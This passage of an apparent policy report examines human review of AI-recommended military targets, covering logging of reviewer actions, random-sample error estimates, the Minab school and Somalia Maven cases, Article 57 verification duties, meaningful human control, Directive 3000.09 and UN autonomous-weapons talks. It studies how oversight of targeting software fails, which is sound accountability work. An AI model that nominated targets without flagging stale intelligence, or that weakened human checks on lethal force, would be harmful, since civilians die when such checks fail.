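| The source data, with the date of each observation | Whether the evidence was old, or several reports came from one sensor |
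| The reviewer's actions, including their first judgement and the files they opened | Whether the reviewer examined the evidence or only agreed |
| The time spent on each step | Whether there was enough time for the required checks |
| The reasons for approving or refusing, and who decided | Whether the mistake was in the facts, the reasoning or the decision |

The system has to save the screen itself, because running the software again may give a different result after developers retrain the model or someone corrects the database. In the Minab case, a saved screen would show whether Maven passed on the databases' warnings. At 5 megabytes per screen, 5,000 nominations a day take up 25 gigabytes, so storage is not a serious obstacle.

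The software version may be harder to recover. In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (2026) followed an imaginary AI programme through the Pentagon's rules for buying software. They found weak or missing guidance on tracing models and governing training data. If nobody records which data, model weights and settings went into a release, investigators may be unable to find out why it mislabelled a target.

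*Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) points out that many logs contain enough to replay a decision but not enough to judge whether the process was appropriate. In the Airwars story about Christo, a replay would produce the same score of seven and the same confirmation by the analyst. Only a list of the files the analyst opened would reveal the skipped evidence, and even that list would not show whether the analyst had read those files.

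*Record Sufficiency* (2026) calls for a single record, made at the time of the decision, that is enough to understand the decision. The timing matters because people may describe their reasons differently once they know how a strike turned out. The paper also cites research in which some staff said colleagues had changed the timing or content of records, or falsified them. Software should therefore log times and opened files automatically, and let people add corrections without overwriting the original entry.

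### The strikes in Iraq, February 2024

On the night of 2 February 2024, American forces attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. Central Command's chief technology officer, Schuyler Moore, told Bloomberg that month that computer vision had helped find them. One strike hit a parked car in Iraq and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student who was standing a few metres away.

Two years later, journalists asked whether AI had caused the error. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), from a joint investigation with The Independent, reports the replies. A military spokesperson first said that a comprehensive internal investigation had found "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process". The spokesperson then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was one of the 85 Moore had described.

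The first statement is reassuring only if the investigators had records that would have shown any use of AI. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of American civilian-harm assessments and says the assessments have not covered the technology used to choose targets. The second statement suggests that something simple may have been missing, such as a shared reference number linking each strike to Maven's log.

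The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency has since created a standard notice for intelligence products made with AI. Copying that notice into the strike record would let investigators answer the journalists' question. Investigators would also need to know whether the AI found the car, identified it or ranked it on a list.

### Hitting the aim point

After an attack, analysts carry out a battle damage assessment. The encyclopedia article *Battle damage assessment* lists the Joint Chiefs' questions for it, which include whether the weapon had the desired effect, how much damage it did, whether there was collateral damage to report and whether to attack again. No question on the list covers whether the target was correctly identified in the nomination.

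At Minab, an assessment could have correctly reported that the missiles destroyed the intended building. If analysts then took the building's function from the database, they would have wrongly reported the loss of a naval facility. Assessing collateral damage may not expose the mistake either, because staff who believe a building is military may assume that the people inside were military too.

*"Mistakes" in War* (Hathaway and Khan, 2024) discusses the attack on the Kunduz hospital and the 2021 Kabul drone strike among those that American officials later called mistakes. In both cases, the crews hit what they were aiming at, so an accurate hit doesn't show that the check worked. Following the rules doesn't show it either. In April 2018, an American drone strike in Somalia killed Luul Dahir Mohamed and her four-year-old daughter, who had accepted a ride from some men. A Pentagon inquiry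 accepted that a woman and a child had died but found that the strike had followed standard procedures, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Civilian Harm* (2023).

Damage assessments therefore need a separate question about who or what was hit, with "unknown" as a permitted answer. Useful evidence includes wreckage, rescue work, funerals and local news. The explosion may have destroyed the object, so someone who hasn't seen the original label should also re-examine the pictures taken before the strike. Without these checks, analysts may record a burnt-out crane lorry as a destroyed launcher, and developers may then use its picture to train the next detector, compounding the error.

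### Sending a confirmed error back

Suppose investigators establish that the "launcher" was a crane lorry. The correction then has to reach several places:

1. Hold any pending nominations that came from the same model version or relied on the same evidence.
2. Correct the target's entry in the authoritative database, and search for other entries with the same fault. If the error involved a protected building, add it to the no-strike list.
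3. Add the correctly labelled picture to the training data, and keep similar pictures aside to test the retrained model.
4. Remove the outcome from the case file and use it as a planted error for reviewers.
5. Name someone to confirm that all of this happened.

The cause of a mistake determines which corrections will help. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (2022), based on thousands of incidents, describes a pilot who mistakenly linked information about a threat to a place where there were civilians and friendly forces. Retraining a detector would not prevent that mistake, but comparing the threat's position with that place might.

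Corrections can also take a long time to start. In August 2026, the Pentagon accepted that two strikes in Yemen in 2025 had killed more than 140 civilians, according to Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026). The Pentagon now has fewer of the staff who would normally pass on such findings, and its inspector general described its civilian-protection work as largely "inactive", ProPublica reports.

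### Early Maven use in Somalia

Without strike records, outsiders have to compare totals. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) uses Airwars data to compare the two years before Maven reached Somalia in December 2017 with the two years after. Airwars compiles its data from official statements, news reports, photos, videos, social media posts and military documents (The Intercept, 2020). The first three rows below come from Bot Mutiny's summary of the study, *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), and the last row is derived from them.

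| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged American strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at least | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Most of the increase in civilian deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The additional strikes therefore account for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher rate accounts for about 19.

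The rise in the share of harmful strikes, from one in seven of the earlier strikes (about 9) to one in five of the later ones (about 31), is weaker evidence than it looks. If the underlying risk had stayed the same, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about a quarter of the time.

The rules for strikes also changed. In March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Strikes there had previously required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration loosened those rules and let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. The Obama administration had already widened the grounds for strikes in 2016, according to The War Horse, so the period before Maven covers several sets of rules.

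The campaign was also growing. The Nation's *Trump's Killing Spree in Somalia* counts 48 strikes in Obama's eight years and 219 in Trump's first four. A drone pilot and strike analyst who served in Somalia in 2018 described "almost no quality control on the vetting of the strikes", according to The Continent's *A US drone killed a Somali mother and her daughter*. Poor vetting could have raised the number of mistakes with or without Maven.

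It is also unclear how much Maven influenced the strikes. It was meant partly to find more targets, so it could have contributed to the larger number of strikes. But by Manson's account, analysts in Somalia soon stopped using its flickering boxes, and the military keeps secret which strikes Maven aided.

Shabibi concludes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm, which is a fair reading of the data. The data don't show that Maven increased harm either, and Shabibi acknowledges that other factors contributed. A better test would compare strikes with and without Maven in the same months and under the same rules. Even monthly figures would help, because if the share of harmful strikes had already risen by the summer of 2017, the new rules would be a more likely cause than Maven.

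The article includes no reply from the Pentagon. A Palantir spokesperson said Maven's technology was critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war", but the published statement includes no figures to support this.

### Estimating the error rate from a random sample

A force has the full list of its nominations, which outsiders lack, so it can estimate its own error rate. Software picks some approved and some refused nominations at random, and a separate team re-examines them with better evidence, without seeing the first decision. Here is an invented month with 500 nominations a day.

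| | Approved | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| All nominations | 13,500 | 1,500 |
| Nominations in the sample | 300 | 150 |
| Wrong nominations in the sample | 12 (4%) | 105 (70%) |
| Estimated wrong nominations in total | 540 | 1,050 |

About 1,590 of the 15,000 nominations were wrong, and the reviewers caught 1,050 of those, or 66%. They also refused about 450 sound ones. About 70% of the refused nominations were wrong, compared with 4% of the approved ones, which shows that the reviewers weren't refusing at random. Sampling only the approved nominations would give the 4%, but not the share of errors that reviewers caught.

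The 4% comes from only 12 errors among the 300, so the true rate is probably between 2.3% and 6.9%, or about 310 to 930 wrong approvals a month. Even if the 300 had contained no errors, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 1%, or 135 wrong approvals a month. At an hour per case, the sample takes 450 hours, which is about two analysts' work each day.

Some cases will remain undecided. If the team finds that 12 of the 300 approved nominations were wrong and can't settle another 30, the error rate in the sample is between 4% and 14%. Leaving out the undecided cases would hide most of that uncertainty. The team also needs evidence beyond what the first reviewers relied on.

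Ideally, the team draws the sample before the attacks, so that it can stop any mistakes it finds. The mistakes it stops should still count as wrong approvals in the estimate. The result also helps show whether planted errors are as hard to catch as real ones. If reviewers catch 80% of planted errors but only 66% of real ones, the planted ones are probably too easy.

A measured error rate could also trigger a pause. Hudson (2026), in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*, notes that the Pentagon has no rule requiring a pause, an independent audit and a public account after grave civilian harm. Hudson compares this with the "error budget" in software engineering, under which developers stop releasing new versions once failures exceed an agreed level. In targeting, a pause that depends on confirmed deaths could come more than a year late, as the Yemen cases show, but a commander with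 a sample could suspend one type of nomination within days. Staff could come to treat any error rate below the limit as acceptable, so each wrong approval still needs correcting.

### Why reviewing only known disasters misleads

Whether an error becomes known depends on who looks for it. US Africa Command has confirmed six civilian deaths in Somalia, while Airwars lists 103 suspected incidents with up to 170 deaths, according to Guardian reporting summarised in Al Jazeera's *ماذا حدث في جمامي؟* ("What happened in Jamaame?"). The two figures are based on different standards of proof, so neither directly measures the error rate.

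AFRICOM confirms a report of civilian harm only if the evidence makes American responsibility more likely than not. It applied this standard to reports of 10 to 12 civilian deaths near Jamaame in November 2025 and did not attribute them to its strikes, according to UA.News' *AFRICOM did not link civilian deaths near Jamaame to US strikes*. It didn't say whether it had interviewed witnesses, and ground fighting in the area makes responsibility hard to establish. AFRICOM has reversed earlier denials in other cases, so an unconfirmed report doesn't show that a strike was free of error. Outside checking has also become harder. AFRICOM stopped publishing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025, and has carried out at least 104 strikes in Somalia in 2026, according to DeCamp's *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (2026).

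Known cases also give a distorted picture of what causes errors. Suppose a force mistakenly attacks 100 buildings and 400 vehicles. If 40% of the building errors become public but only 2% of the vehicle errors do, investigators will see 40 building cases and 8 vehicle cases. They may then focus on causes of building errors, such as old database entries, although four-fifths of the errors involved vehicles.

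Investigators who study only disasters also have no successful checks to compare them with. They might find that the reviewer spent less than a minute on the target in each of ten disasters. That would point to haste if most correct approvals took ten minutes, but would explain little if those approvals also took less than a minute.

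## What the law and meaningful human control require

Whether an approval that took less than a minute broke the law depends on what else the attacker could have done. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires people who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective and isn't civilian or specially protected. They must also cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that they were wrong. (Weighing the expected harm to civilians against the military gain is a separate duty, and an attack on a correctly identified target can still breach it.)

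The duty is to check the target, so the outcome of an attack doesn't settle whether anyone breached it. A force that checks nothing breaches Article 57 even if it happens to hit a real launcher. If it hits a school after doing everything feasible to verify the target, it may not have breached the article. Human Rights Watch applies the same reasoning to software. It argues that an attacker can't verify a target without knowing how the system behaves in the conditions of its use, so attacking with a system whose effects nobody can anticipate is unlawful even if no civilian is harmed. On that view, a unit with no test results for its detector in snow has a legal problem as well as a technical one.

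More than 170 states have joined the Protocol, but the United States, Israel, Iran, India and Pakistan have not. Customary law, the unwritten rules that states follow because they consider them binding, still applies to these five countries, and the Red Cross's study of customary law lists the duty to verify targets among those rules. The United States disputes parts of the study, but its Law of War Manual also requires feasible precautions to verify targets, so the disagreement is mostly about how much checking the duty requires.

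### "Feasible" and cases of doubt

The usual definition of "feasible" comes from a 1996 protocol on landmines, which the United States has joined. Feasible precautions are those that are "practicable or practically possible", given all the circumstances at the time, both humanitarian and military. Britain adopted nearly the same words when it joined Additional Protocol I.

What is feasible therefore depends on the attacker's means. A force that can get a new satellite picture of a town within a day has to consider doing so, whereas a militia with no satellites does not. A committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing campaign for the prosecutor of the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal called the duty "high but not absolute". It said commanders must have an effective system for gathering intelligence about targets and must use the technical means available to identify them. But it advised against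 charging anyone over the bombing of the Chinese embassy, partly because another agency had given the senior leaders wrong information. So even when a working check would have prevented a strike, it is possible that nobody is guilty under the law.

The Protocol also requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian if there is doubt about their status. If there is doubt about whether a normally civilian building, such as a house or school, is being used for military purposes, attackers must presume that it isn't. Britain interprets the rule on people as applying only when substantial doubt remains after the available information has been assessed. It also holds that the rule doesn't override a commander's duty to protect their own forces. The Pentagon rejected such a presumption for years, but in July 2023 it revised its manual to instruct commanders to presume that people and objects are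 protected unless the available information indicates otherwise.

No treaty sets a numerical limit on how much doubt about a target is acceptable. A detection with a well-calibrated score of 0.9 has a one-in-ten chance of being wrong, and the law doesn't specify whether that is too high. But the law requires attackers to make any feasible check that could reduce the doubt, so a reviewer who could open a sharper image can't rely on the score alone.

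The rule also works only if somebody has a doubt. An officer has no obvious reason to doubt an outdated database entry like the one for the Minab school, but a warning that the entry is old would provide one.

### Time pressure that the attacker created

AI systems make attacks faster, which leaves less time for verification. Human Rights Watch argues that a force that chooses a fast method can't use the resulting lack of time to excuse skipping precautions. Otherwise, buying faster software would give the force more legal leeway.

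The opposing argument starts from the definition, in which "all circumstances" includes military ones. Speed can be a military advantage, because an overwhelming attack on the first day may destroy missiles that would have killed people on the second. An officer who has to approve 300 targets before dawn also has only until dawn, whoever chose the schedule, and it seems unfair to judge that officer as if there had been a week.

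These arguments partly concern different people. Article 57 applies to those who plan an attack as well as those who decide on it, so a planner who gave an officer only two minutes may have violated it even if the officer did everything feasible in that time. The treaty doesn't explicitly say this, and no international court appears to have ruled on the point for AI-assisted targeting. Human Rights Watch's wording, that a party "should not be able to" use such pressure as a defence, reads partly as a proposal for how the law should work.

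It helps to ask what created the deadline for a particular target. If a missile is approaching a ship, the enemy set the deadline. If a launcher is about to drive into a tunnel, the deadline is also real, although letting the launcher escape may be acceptable. A building that has been on file for a decade has no deadline of its own. The need for surprise may justify attacking a naval base on the first morning of a war, but it doesn't explain why nobody checked the base's buildings in the months before, or why every one of them had to be on the first day's list.

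Human Rights Watch's position doesn't forbid speed, as long as the force properly checks every target it attacks.

### The UN finding on Minab

On 17 September 2026, the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran reported reasonable grounds to believe that American forces had struck the Minab school and that the strike was a war crime. According to Reuters' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, the mission found that the school was clearly identifiable as civilian, found no evidence of military use, and called the attack indiscriminate.

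The mission's most important conclusion was that the failure to update the intelligence and confirm the target was more than negligence, because the United States had acted while "aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object". Going ahead despite a known risk is recklessness, whereas negligence is failing to notice a risk that a careful person would have noticed.

This distinction gives legal weight to on-screen warnings. CNN's sources said senior commanders approved records that the software had flagged as needing verification. If that is true, the flags would be evidence that someone knew about the risk. A force can't avoid the problem by removing the warnings, because Article 57 would still require it to check its targets.

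The mission's account differs in one respect from what American officials told reporters. The mission said the United States had relied on inadequately verified intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, while the officials said the building's classification was outdated. Both may be true, though they call for different checks. A new picture of the playground would have corrected the classification, but a report of a person's whereabouts needs a second source and a check of who else is there.

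The American mission in Geneva didn't immediately respond to the findings. US officials had previously said that their operations follow the law of armed conflict. In June, President Trump, citing an investigation, said that "nobody" had purposefully attacked the school. That answers an accusation of deliberately targeting children, but recklessness doesn't require such a purpose. The fact-finding mission reached a similar conclusion about a strike on a sports centre in Lamerd. Central Command had denied in March that its forces launched any strikes there that day.

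A fact-finding mission can't convict anyone, and its standard of "reasonable grounds to believe" is lower than the one a criminal court applies. Lawyers also disagree about whether recklessness is enough to convict someone of attacking civilians. Judges at the Yugoslavia tribunal held that it was, but the International Criminal Court's statute generally requires intent and knowledge. In March, Human Rights Watch argued more narrowly that the United States had clearly failed to take all feasible precautions. A state can be responsible for that failure even if no individual is guilty of a crime.

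### From Article 36 to two conditions for control

The law requires verification but doesn't specify how much of it a person must do. Campaigners proposed "meaningful human control" as a standard for the human role. Article 36, a British group named after Additional Protocol I's article on reviewing new weapons, first used the phrase in April 2013, in a paper calling for such control over individual attacks.

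Heather Roff and Richard Moyes explained the idea in a 2016 briefing paper for the group. They start from the claims that using force without any human control is unacceptable, and that a person who presses a fire button in response to a computer's prompt, without understanding the situation, isn't really in control. The second claim applies directly to AI targeting systems, although most of the debate since then has been about weapons that fire without anyone pressing a button.

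The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave the phrase a more exact meaning in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They adapted a theory of moral responsibility by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, in which people control what they do if it results from a decision-making process that is their own and responds to reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turn this into two conditions:

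- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them.
- **Tracing:** its outcome can be traced to at least one person, among those who designed or used it, who understands what the system can do and recognises that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

The system here includes people, procedures, databases and software. Neither condition requires a person to approve each attack. A weapon could satisfy the first condition with nobody watching if it reliably held fire near schools, while staff who approve everything on their screens could fail it.

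### A reviewer with an approve button

Applying the tracking condition means changing a fact that ought to matter and seeing whether the result changes. Everyone involved in the Minab strike presumably agreed that schools should not be attacked. But the building's change from barracks to school made no difference to the nomination or the approval, so the system didn't respond to a reason that its users held.

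Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven don't put a number on tracking, but a rough measure for a reviewer is

responsiveness = c − f

where c is the share of wrong nominations that the reviewer refuses and f the share of sound ones. A reviewer who accepts everything scores 0, and so does one who refuses half of all nominations at random. If a fifth of the errors are women, a reviewer who only checks that each person is male scores 0.2. One who uses independent evidence to refuse 90% of the wrong nominations and 5% of the sound ones scores 0.85.

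An average can hide a total failure on one kind of case. Suppose 90 of 100 wrong nominations are mislabelled lorries and 10 are schools with outdated entries. A reviewer who catches every lorry and no schools has a c of 0.9 overall but 0 for schools. The measure therefore needs a separate figure for each kind of mistake that matters. It also covers only the cases that reach the reviewer, so it leaves out people the software failed to detect.

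The harder problem with tracking is deciding whose reasons count. If commanders knowingly accepted a 10% error rate for Lavender, the system may have tracked their reasons quite well, even if it failed to track those behind the law. A force that uses this condition has to include its legal duties among the relevant reasons, or it could meet the condition by lowering its own standards.

The tracing condition fails if each person understands only one part of the process. An engineer may know how often the detector errs but never have seen this target. The reviewer has seen the target but may not know what the software leaves unchecked. The commander has authority over the attack but may have read only a summary. The log would show who clicked the approval button, but that person would not have understood the whole process. After Minab, some officials said staff had expected Maven to flag stale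 intelligence, while Palantir said others were responsible for the data.

Responsibility could then fall on the reviewer just because the reviewer was nearest to the attack. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Tracing allows a better answer because the responsible person may be the commander who set the pace or the official who accepted the software. That person must also understand how their decision affects the checks.

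### The American standard

In the United States, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires rigorous verification of hardware and software, and realistic tests. People who authorise or operate the weapons must use "appropriate care" and follow the law of war, according to the Department of War's summary.

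The phrase about human judgment dates from the directive's 2012 version. Human Rights Watch (2023) welcomed its recognition that human judgment matters but criticised the Pentagon for leaving it ambiguous. American diplomats defended the flexibility in a 2018 paper for the UN talks, arguing that the right amount of human involvement varies with the weapon and the situation, and that manual control can make an attack less accurate. For example, a homing missile that corrects its own course may be safer for civilians than one that a person steers. But this flexibility also makes it hard to prove that any particular review fell short.

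The directive may not cover a system like Maven at all. It excludes autonomous and semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems", which may include software that only recommends targets. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software that combines sensor data and selects targets is a weapon system in its own right, and that the Pentagon should update its definitions accordingly. Reviewers would benefit because the directive's testing requirements would then apply to the software that produces the target nominations they review.

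Pentagon statements often describe a stricter rule than the directive contains. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, the department says the directive maintains that a human operator "has always been in the loop". But the directive also covers weapons that select and engage targets without further human intervention once activated. The statement is accurate only if "in the loop" includes the person who activated the weapon. In the more common usage that Just Security describes, a human "in the loop" roughly corresponds to a semi-autonomous weapon, and a person who only supervises is "on the loop".

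With a person in the loop, an unanswered nomination doesn't lead to an attack, but with a person on the loop, the attack goes ahead unless they intervene, which a distracted or overloaded supervisor may not do. Bloomberg News' *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that the Pentagon's April 2026 targeting doctrine foresees a move towards on-the-loop supervision, with "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The doctrine also warns against over-reliance on AI without human oversight and keeps commanders responsible for following the law of war. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI doesn't autonomously select or strike targets.

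The directive may already have changed. On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. The update is meant to account for AI's growing capabilities, according to AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026). By early December, there was no reliable public report that the Pentagon had issued the update, though it could have done so without an announcement. Anyone judging a check made after the summer of 2026 should find out which version of the directive applied.

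Having a rule also doesn't ensure that projects follow it. In October 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) published a survey of officials from ten Pentagon AI projects, some of which identify targets. The survey covered the department's 2021 principles for responsible AI, which are non-binding guidance. Four of the ten said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the principles, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system in use, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The office that helps teach the principles had filled three of its ten authorised posts. Ten projects out of more than 300 are too few to establish a rate for the whole department, and some were at an early stage. But a lack of monitoring is a particular problem for reviewers, because they need to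 know how often the software has recently been wrong.

### The UN text and the Red Cross position

The UN talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. On 4 September 2026, the convention's group of governmental experts adopted a report with elements of a possible instrument. The experts agreed on the elements but did not decide whether they should be legally binding (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?*, 2026).

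An earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), shows what the group meant by human control. It calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and lists ways to provide it:

- people in a responsible chain of command assess the legal obligations
- they can anticipate the weapon's effects, partly by limiting the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks
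- the weapon can't significantly change its mission without human intervention
- people can deactivate it in time, or it can disable or destroy itself

The draft also asks states to train operators, provide understandable displays, reduce automation bias and investigate incidents. These measures are more specific than the American directive's phrase, although "context-appropriate" leaves similar room for argument. An army could limit its weapon to one valley for an hour and still disagree with its critics about whether the limit was strict enough.

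In August, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) commented on the next version, the July draft. According to the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the draft still defined autonomous weapons, required human judgement and control, and banned using weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit. It also required the weapons' operation to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. The ICRC considered this enough to start negotiating a treaty, but wanted two additions.

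One of the rules the ICRC recommends is a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which such weapons wouldn't pose a significant risk of unlawful attacks, including on soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. A sensor may detect a soldier's outline but miss the signs of surrender.

The other would limit autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military "by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. Earlier drafts contained this limit, but the July version dropped it. A system can still mislabel something as a tank, but a tank doesn't become a civilian object when its use changes. Other objects become lawful targets only through their use, purpose or location, and can stop being lawful targets. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then goes back to carrying civilians.

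The same distinction is useful for targets that people approve. To check the identity of an object that is military by nature, the reviewer mostly has to recognise it and rule out a wreck or decoy. For a house, bus or office, the reviewer also has to establish what people are using it for now. Staff who are short of time should therefore spend more of it on the second group.

### Why an approve button may take a system outside the definition

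The draft text by the UN Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems covers weapons that can find, choose and attack a target "without intervention by a human operator". If the software can't start an attack until a person approves the target, that approval looks like an intervention. If so, the system falls outside the definition, and the draft's requirements for human control don't apply to it.

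The draft doesn't set a minimum for the intervention, so a reviewer who clicks after two seconds has intervened just as much as one who spends an hour with the original pictures. Adding a button could therefore exempt a weapon from the proposed rules without adding any real control.

This exclusion may not cover a weapon that has an automatic mode, even while a person approves its targets, because the definition refers to what a system *can* do. It might also matter whether the button only confirms a selection that has already taken effect. The draft states that the existing law of war governs all weapons and methods of warfare, so Article 57 still applies to a target that a person approves.

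| Standard | What it covers | What it requires | Does it cover advice that a person must approve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 (Department of Defense) | Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons | Designs that allow "appropriate" human judgment | Doubtful, if the software isn't a weapon system |
| UN draft of December 2025 (GGE on LAWS) | Weapons that can attack without an operator's intervention | "Context-appropriate" judgement and control, with limits on where, when and what the weapon attacks | Probably not |
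| Proposed treaty additions (ICRC) | The same weapons as the UN text | No targeting of people, and only objects that are military by nature | Probably not |
| June 2026 briefing (Human Rights Watch) | AI that supports decisions to use force | Meaningful human control, at a speed and scale that users can cope with | Yes |

The United Kingdom and other allies use their own wording. The Cove, an Australian Army website, identifies three official wordings among Australia's coalition partners, all based on the same law. Officers from different countries who review a target together could therefore be following different policies, but none of these policies replaces the duty to verify.

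### The November 2026 decision

The convention's parties met in Geneva in November 2026 to decide what to do with the experts' work. After five days, they agreed on 21 November to spend two more years on an international instrument. The experts will also recommend whether it should be a binding protocol, according to Anews. They didn't receive a mandate to negotiate a treaty.

The dispute was partly about wording, and the parties settled on "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate", as Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. The convention has 128 parties and decides by consensus, so a single country can block a decision.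 In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee, which decides by vote, had supported a call for negotiations.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC called it a missed opportunity, and the campaign Stop Killer Robots described the mandate as "watered-down". The outcome is a modest advance on the previous review conference. The new mandate has an instrument as its goal, whereas the 2021 meeting, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021), produced only ten days of further talks on possible measures.

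Supporters of a treaty could instead negotiate outside the convention, as states did for landmines and cluster munitions. They wouldn't need American, Russian or Israeli consent, but the treaty wouldn't bind those countries unless they joined.

### Existing law, a treaty or a moratorium

Governments that oppose a new treaty can point out that the law of war already applies to every weapon and puts its duties on people, whatever technology they use. The Minab strike supports part of their case. If the UN mission is right, the strike broke existing law, and a treaty based on the experts' definition probably wouldn't have covered it, because people approved the target. A detailed rule might also become outdated, or prevent a force from adopting software that makes fewer mistakes than people do. In 2021, the United States proposed a non-binding code of conduct instead of a treaty.

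Supporters of a treaty reply that general duties are too easy to interpret loosely. An officer can't tell from "feasible" and "appropriate" whether two minutes and one picture are enough to verify a target, and the attacker usually holds the evidence needed to judge the decision afterwards. A ban on targeting people, or a limit on the area a weapon may search, is easier for soldiers to follow and for outsiders to judge. But this argument is strongest for weapons that choose their own targets. A treaty would need another chapter or a broader definition to improve how people review targets that software recommends.

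To address that gap, Human Rights Watch separately proposes that states stop using any AI system, including language models, "as the basis for targeting decisions" until they have safeguards in place. Those include reliable data, predictable and explainable systems, openness about how forces use them, and enough time and information for people to make real decisions.

The case for stopping first is that armed forces are using these systems before outsiders can tell how often the systems are wrong. The Pentagon has published no detection error rates for the Iran campaign, and no public experiment shows how many wrong target nominations serving military reviewers catch. Regulators would normally make a company wait to sell a medical test with so little evidence behind it.

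The main objection to a moratorium is that it could lead to more civilian deaths if the software prevents more harm than it causes, since people without AI also attack the wrong targets, as they did in Kabul in 2021. States at war are also unlikely to give up a tool that their enemy keeps, and outsiders can't easily detect software on a classified network. The proposal also doesn't specify how reliable a system must be before the moratorium ends.

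The first objection depends partly on what "basis" means. If it covers every use of AI, the moratorium would stop the use of programs that detect a child in the picture or find a school on a public map. A narrower version could bar software from proposing targets but let it flag problems with targets that people propose. That would keep some of the protective uses, though a force would lose much of the speed it bought the software for.

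### Five conditions that a check can fail

The law and the theories of control suggest that the person doing the check needs five things. Verification under Article 57 requires information and time, and tracing requires understanding and responsibility. The person also needs the authority to affect the attack by refusing, because a refusal that changes nothing can't make the system respond to reasons. Each condition is more useful as a test that a particular check can fail than as a general aim.

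| Condition | Test | The check fails if |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Ask for dated evidence of the target's position and its identity, from outside the nomination | The reviewer saw only the machine's output or copies of it |
| Time | Add up the shortest realistic time for each required step and compare it with the log | The approval came sooner, and nobody else had done and signed for the missing steps |
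| Understanding | Ask the reviewer what the software doesn't check and how often it errs in these conditions, then put the same questions to its developers | The answers differ on something that affects the target |
| Authority | Refuse a target in an exercise and follow what happens to it | The target still reaches the unit that fires |
| Responsibility | Ask who answers for the claim that this target was lawful, then ask that person | Nobody accepts, or the person who does lacked one of the other four |

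Suppose that checking a building requires opening the newest picture (one minute), comparing it with the picture used for the database entry (three), searching public maps (two), reading warnings and analysts' remarks (two) and writing down the reason (one). A reviewer who approves after two minutes can't have done all nine minutes of work. Twenty minutes would be long enough, but the time alone doesn't prove that the reviewer completed every step.

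The understanding test would have taken little effort to run before the Iran campaign. Someone could have asked both Central Command's staff and Palantir whether Maven checked for outdated records. If the reports about the staff's expectations are right, the two answers would have differed, and commanders could have assigned a person to do that check.

A reviewer who lacks time, information or authority can't make up for it with more of the others. The crews in Kabul had eight hours but never found the information that would have corrected them. The analyst who noticed the changes at Minab had the information but not the authority to correct the database entry. Britain reads Article 57 as placing the duty to cancel an attack only on people who have both the authority and the practical possibility of doing so. If a reviewer has neither, someone else has to hold that duty and hear the reviewer's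 doubts in time to act on them.

Meeting all five conditions doesn't prove that the attacker did everything feasible. A reviewer may have had one good picture when a better one was available, or misjudged what the picture showed. But if a check fails one of the conditions, anyone who claims that the reviewer controlled the decision needs to give a specific explanation.

Air defence is the hardest case, because an operator who has two seconds to decide can't meet the time condition. If anyone exercised meaningful control, it was the officer who chose the firing criteria, tested them against known civil flights and decided when the automatic mode could be on. The five tests apply to that officer's decisions, and the record should name them as well as the operator who pressed the button.
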